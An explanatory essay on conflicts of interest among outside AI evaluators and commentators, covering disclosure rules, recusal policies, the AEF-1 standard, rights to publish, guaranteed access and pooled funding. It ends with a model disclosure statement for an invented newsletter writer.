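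Finally, exaggerated accusations can draw attention away from real conflicts of interest. METR could answer the claim about Anthropic's payroll by saying that it takes no money from frontier developers. That answer doesn't address its dependence on developers for access to models, which METR has said affected its work. A narrower charge is harder to dismiss. For example, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after Ahmed reported its AI panel's ties to donors.

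Readers may not distinguish a narrow charge from an inflated one. If they react like the participants in Barnes and colleagues' experiments, an evaluator with a minor, disclosed tie could lose as much trust as one who falsified a result.

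## Which safeguards reduce the problem?

Safeguards can reduce the pressure on Joan Pell, the invented newsletter writer, without proof that she is captured. Journals can make authors list their ties, evaluators can keep staff with conflicts of interest off a project, and developers can promise in writing not to cut off their critics. But each safeguard addresses only some of the ways a tie can change a judgement. If Pell tells readers that she gets previews, for instance, she will still be just as afraid of losing the previews.

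### What the philosophers asked for

In their open letter of July 2026, O'Connor and Callender ask philosophy journals to make authors disclose any conflict of interest that could reasonably seem related to their research. The passages reproduced in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* cover jobs, consulting, grants and investments, as well as ties that involve no money, such as past affiliations, unpaid work, free use of data or models, and close personal relationships with a company's employees. Under this rule, a philosopher in Pell's position would have to disclose her previews even if the developer had never paid her.

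About 170 people had signed when O'Connor and Callender explained their reasons in a blog post. In the comments, the philosopher Patrick Lin said he had signed too, but worried about the burden of disclosure. He asked whether a paid trip to an AI conference would count, and said he probably couldn't work out who had sponsored all his trips over the past 20 years. O'Connor answered that the effort shouldn't stop philosophers from exposing attempts at industry influence. Callender thought there was no fixed line, but said lavish conferences in Hawaii, open only to people who had never advocated regulating AI, would look questionable.

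Another commenter, J.P. Loo, suggested a public register that each author keeps up to date and links to. A register would suit a newsletter writer even better than a philosopher, because the newsletter writer publishes every week but her ties change slowly.

In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Victor Kumar accepts disclosure of industry funding but thinks the letter's clause on personal relationships is too broad. He also objects to its call for retroactive disclosures, because it applies a norm that didn't exist when the authors submitted their work. That is a good reason not to punish anyone for an old omission, but a journal could still add a note about an old grant without accusing the author of misconduct. Personal relationships are harder to disclose because a friend who works at OpenAI hasn't agreed to be named in a philosopher's paper, but authors could describe the relationship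 without naming the friend.

Kumar worries more that disclosure could lead to bans on authors with AI funding, or to informal punishment of people who disclose it. O'Connor and Callender had written that journals "may wish to do more than require disclosure". Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company and supports disclosure, also asked about this. Callender replied that he and O'Connor were advocating "transparency, not disassociation", though he thinks public health researchers are right to refuse tobacco money. He also mentioned a middle course at the University of California, where accepting tobacco money triggers a special review.

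Authors may also not comply with disclosure rules. O'Connor and Callender point to *Science* and *Nature*, which already require disclosures of this kind, but Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues found that authors in such journals often left out ties that the policies covered. Philosophy journals would need to check at least a sample of the statements they receive.

### Does disclosure improve the advice?

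Even an honest disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars more closely sent the estimators suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when the estimates were high.

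Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, so they ended up worse off than those who hadn't been told, while the advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. An adviser who expects people to discount her suggestion may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned.

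These advisers couldn't refuse the conflict of interest, and they had no reputation to protect. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, which made their advice better. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019), Sah found that disclosure could also reduce bias among advisers who saw putting clients first as part of their job.

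In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that disclosing a conflict of interest sometimes made people trust advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when people could decide in private, as newsletter readers normally do.

None of these experiments involved AI commentators, but they suggest that a disclosure rule would do the most good before Pell accepts her first preview, because she might decline it if she had to mention it in every review. Once she depends on the previews, disclosure mainly helps her readers, who still have to guess how much to discount her praise.

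### Recusal and money at Transluce

Recusal keeps people off work in which they have a conflict, so readers don't have to guess at the conflict's effect. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, last updated on 3 November 2026, is a useful example because Transluce publishes both its rules and how much of its money comes from developers' staff. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The companies themselves gave nothing.

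Transluce bars anyone who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in it, personally or through a spouse, partner or dependant, from evaluating that developer's systems. Staff, board members and contractors must report other potential conflicts, which Transluce may handle with recusal or extra scrutiny. The organisation holds no equity in developers and refuses funding that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits.

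These rules stop an evaluator from raising the value of her own shares with a favourable report, but they leave the organisation dependent on its donors. If Transluce recuses an employee who owns Anthropic shares and assigns a colleague who owns none, the colleague's salary still comes from a budget to which Anthropic employees contributed almost a third. Anthropic can't cancel their gifts. A hundred small donors would also be safer than one large one, but the policy doesn't give the number of donors.

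Transluce also doesn't cap such funding. It may accept money from developers, including payment for evaluations, if it discloses this, though it had done no paid evaluations by the date of the update. The published funding shares also count only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic with valuable stock and donated a week later wouldn't be included. Counting former employees who still hold stock would close that gap.

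A cap on donations from any one developer's employees would be expensive. In 2025, Anthropic employees gave $32 of every $100 Transluce received. If Transluce had capped such donations at 10% of its revenue, it could have kept only about $7.60 of that $32, because the $68 from other sources would have had to make up at least 90% of the total. It would have lost nearly a quarter of its budget unless it found new donors. Reuter and Zitzewitz's study of fund advertising suggests that the size of a funder's share may matter, but nobody has shown what share of donations is safe for an AI evaluator.

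### What AEF-1 misses

Transluce designed its policy to fit AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's December 2025 standard for outside evaluations. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so it helped set the standard it follows.

AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and apply a conflict-of-interest policy, and to disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. A checklist covers specific ties, including whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

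That word creates the gaps in employment disclosure that Bak-Coleman criticised. He compares the checklist with the journal *PNAS*'s policy, which covers competing interests from the previous 48 months. One person working on METR's October assessment of Anthropic was talking to the company about a job, but METR could accurately answer "No" on the checklist because the person didn't work there yet. Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required.

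He also notes that the rule on control covers only the developer being evaluated. A rival developer could control the evaluator without breaking the rule, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival held. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. Bak-Coleman found nothing in the public announcements to show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations have a stricter rule for medical guideline panels. People with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations affected.

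The forum could fix the employment question by also asking about jobs and consulting in the past four years and any current talks about a job. Disclosure may be enough for an old job, since barring everyone who once worked for a developer would exclude many of the people who know how developers operate. But someone negotiating a salary with Anthropic can reasonably wait until the talks end before assessing the company. Because a checklist will always miss something, the forum could also add a general question like METR's about what a reasonable outsider would think.

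### A right to publish

Recusal doesn't help if the developer can stop an honest evaluator from publishing. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter dated 18 September 2026, addresses this problem for evaluators who work inside a company. More than 200 people have signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, and as much access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments. Under their proposal, companies could remove material only for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Companies couldn't own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. The signatories also want several evaluation groups in each company, free to say where they disagree.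 This might reduce the risk that a team working beside a developer's staff slowly adopts their views, provided the groups don't all come from the same social circle.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose similar terms, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They also propose that companies tell evaluators why they refuse to show them something. They mention "cooling-off periods" in evaluators' contracts as one way to protect trade secrets. Banning evaluators from taking a job at the company for, say, a year after an assessment would also make it harder for them to use a lenient report to get hired there, but it might put off some good candidates for evaluator roles.

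A contract of this kind directly blocks censorship, which matters because both Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It protects an evaluator's conclusions better than the evidence behind them, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show. An independent arbitrator with access to the full report could check whether each redaction was justified, but the developer would have to trust one more outsider with its secrets.

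The open letter can't bind a company, and even a public promise can shrink, as Mowshowitz thinks Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access did.

### Access by rule

The signatories also want protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and lost funding. But a developer can punish a critic by not inviting her back, and she would struggle to prove the reason. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines joint testing of AI systems, recommends multi-year written terms that specify how long access lasts and how participants renew it.

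The earlier model of Pell's fear shows how this could help. With a 5% risk of losing access worth 100 a month and a discount factor of 0.9, her threshold for publishing a criticism was 45. If the developer guarantees her previews for the next 12 months, she can lose only those from the thirteenth month on, so the threshold becomes

*p* × *d*¹³ × *v* / (1 − *d*) = 0.05 × 0.254 × 100 / 0.1 ≈ 13

That improvement is large only because this Pell is impatient. For a Pell who plans decades ahead, with a discount factor of 0.99, the guarantee lowers the threshold only from 495 to 439. Fair renewal rules would help her more. If they convinced her that the risk was 1% instead of 5%, her threshold would fall to 99 even without the guarantee.

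The best evidence for access rules comes from research on stock analysts. The favouritism that Chen and Matsumoto detected was no longer visible after American regulators banned selective disclosure.

A developer could offer previews of new models to every reviewer who meets a published standard. If too many qualified, it could hold a lottery, which would prevent it from favouring reviewers who criticise it mildly. A lottery would also give researchers a comparison group they now lack, made up of reviewers who wanted access but missed it by chance. However, a developer that had to offer previews to everyone or no one might stop offering them, which would leave reviewers less time to test each model. Giving more people early access would also lead to more leaks.

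### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator with guaranteed access may still worry that the developer won't hire it again. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another.

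One proposal would legally require AI companies to pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose an evaluator for each job, and a company could object only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. Evaluators wouldn't earn more for a favourable result. They also wouldn't earn more for finding extra failures, which removes a financial reason to exaggerate danger. All four people behind the proposal belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may have an interest in the growth of independent evaluation.

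Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing arrangements, none of which does everything they want:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Weakness as a model for AI |
|---|---|---|
| US board that oversees company auditors | Public companies and brokers, by law | The fees pay for the overseer, while companies still hire their own auditors |
| "Skilled person" reviews of British financial firms | The firm under review | The firm sometimes appoints the reviewer |
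| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million | The trust needs more money from Meta to continue |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | Reviewers need protection from both funders |

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) offers more direct evidence from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

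The experiment changed several things at once, so the central pool may not explain the whole effect. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than checking a judgement that an AI company's safeguards are adequate. Still, this is much stronger evidence than there is for most of the other safeguards, because factories were assigned to the new system at random.

American states have adopted only partial safeguards. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, but the developer hires the auditor. A California law passed in September 2026 lets the state approve qualified evaluators, but developers don't have to use them.

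A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pool their money with help from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. No single company would then pay its own evaluator, but the companies could all stop contributing if they disliked the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators. That body would need safeguards too, because evaluators might hesitate to contradict an organisation that could end both their accreditation and their income. Kalkar and colleagues would put approval and funding under separate management for this reason. Public money also has risks, since a government that wants its country to win an AI race may not welcome an alarming report.

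### A statement for one writer

Pooled funds and embedded contracts won't do much for someone who writes a newsletter alone. Pell can't recuse herself without leaving her subscribers with no review, although she could pay a writer without previews to assess the developer's safety report. The cheapest thing she can do is put a short statement at the top of each review, covering what she gets, who can take it away and what she agreed to in return. For example:

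> The developer let me use this model five days before release and could end my early access at any time. I agreed not to publish before launch day, but accepted no other limits on what I could write. The company didn't see this review in advance and has never paid me. A close friend works there. About a fifth of my paying subscribers work for AI developers. My ethics page has a dated list of all my ties.

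This statement takes less than a minute to read, and the friend stays anonymous. If Pell had signed a confidentiality agreement, she should say so and describe the subjects it covers, as far as she is allowed to. A writer whose salary comes from a grant from a foundation that campaigns about the dangers of AI should publish the same kind of statement, including whether the foundation can decline to renew the grant.

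Judging by the coin experiment, a statement like this might make Pell feel free to be kinder to the developer. The lawsuit experiment by Babcock and colleagues suggests that she can guard against that by forming a view before she has a side. Before she accepts the preview, she could ask for the safety report, write a provisional verdict, and send it to a colleague with no ties to the company. If her published verdict is milder, she should tell her readers what she learned in between.
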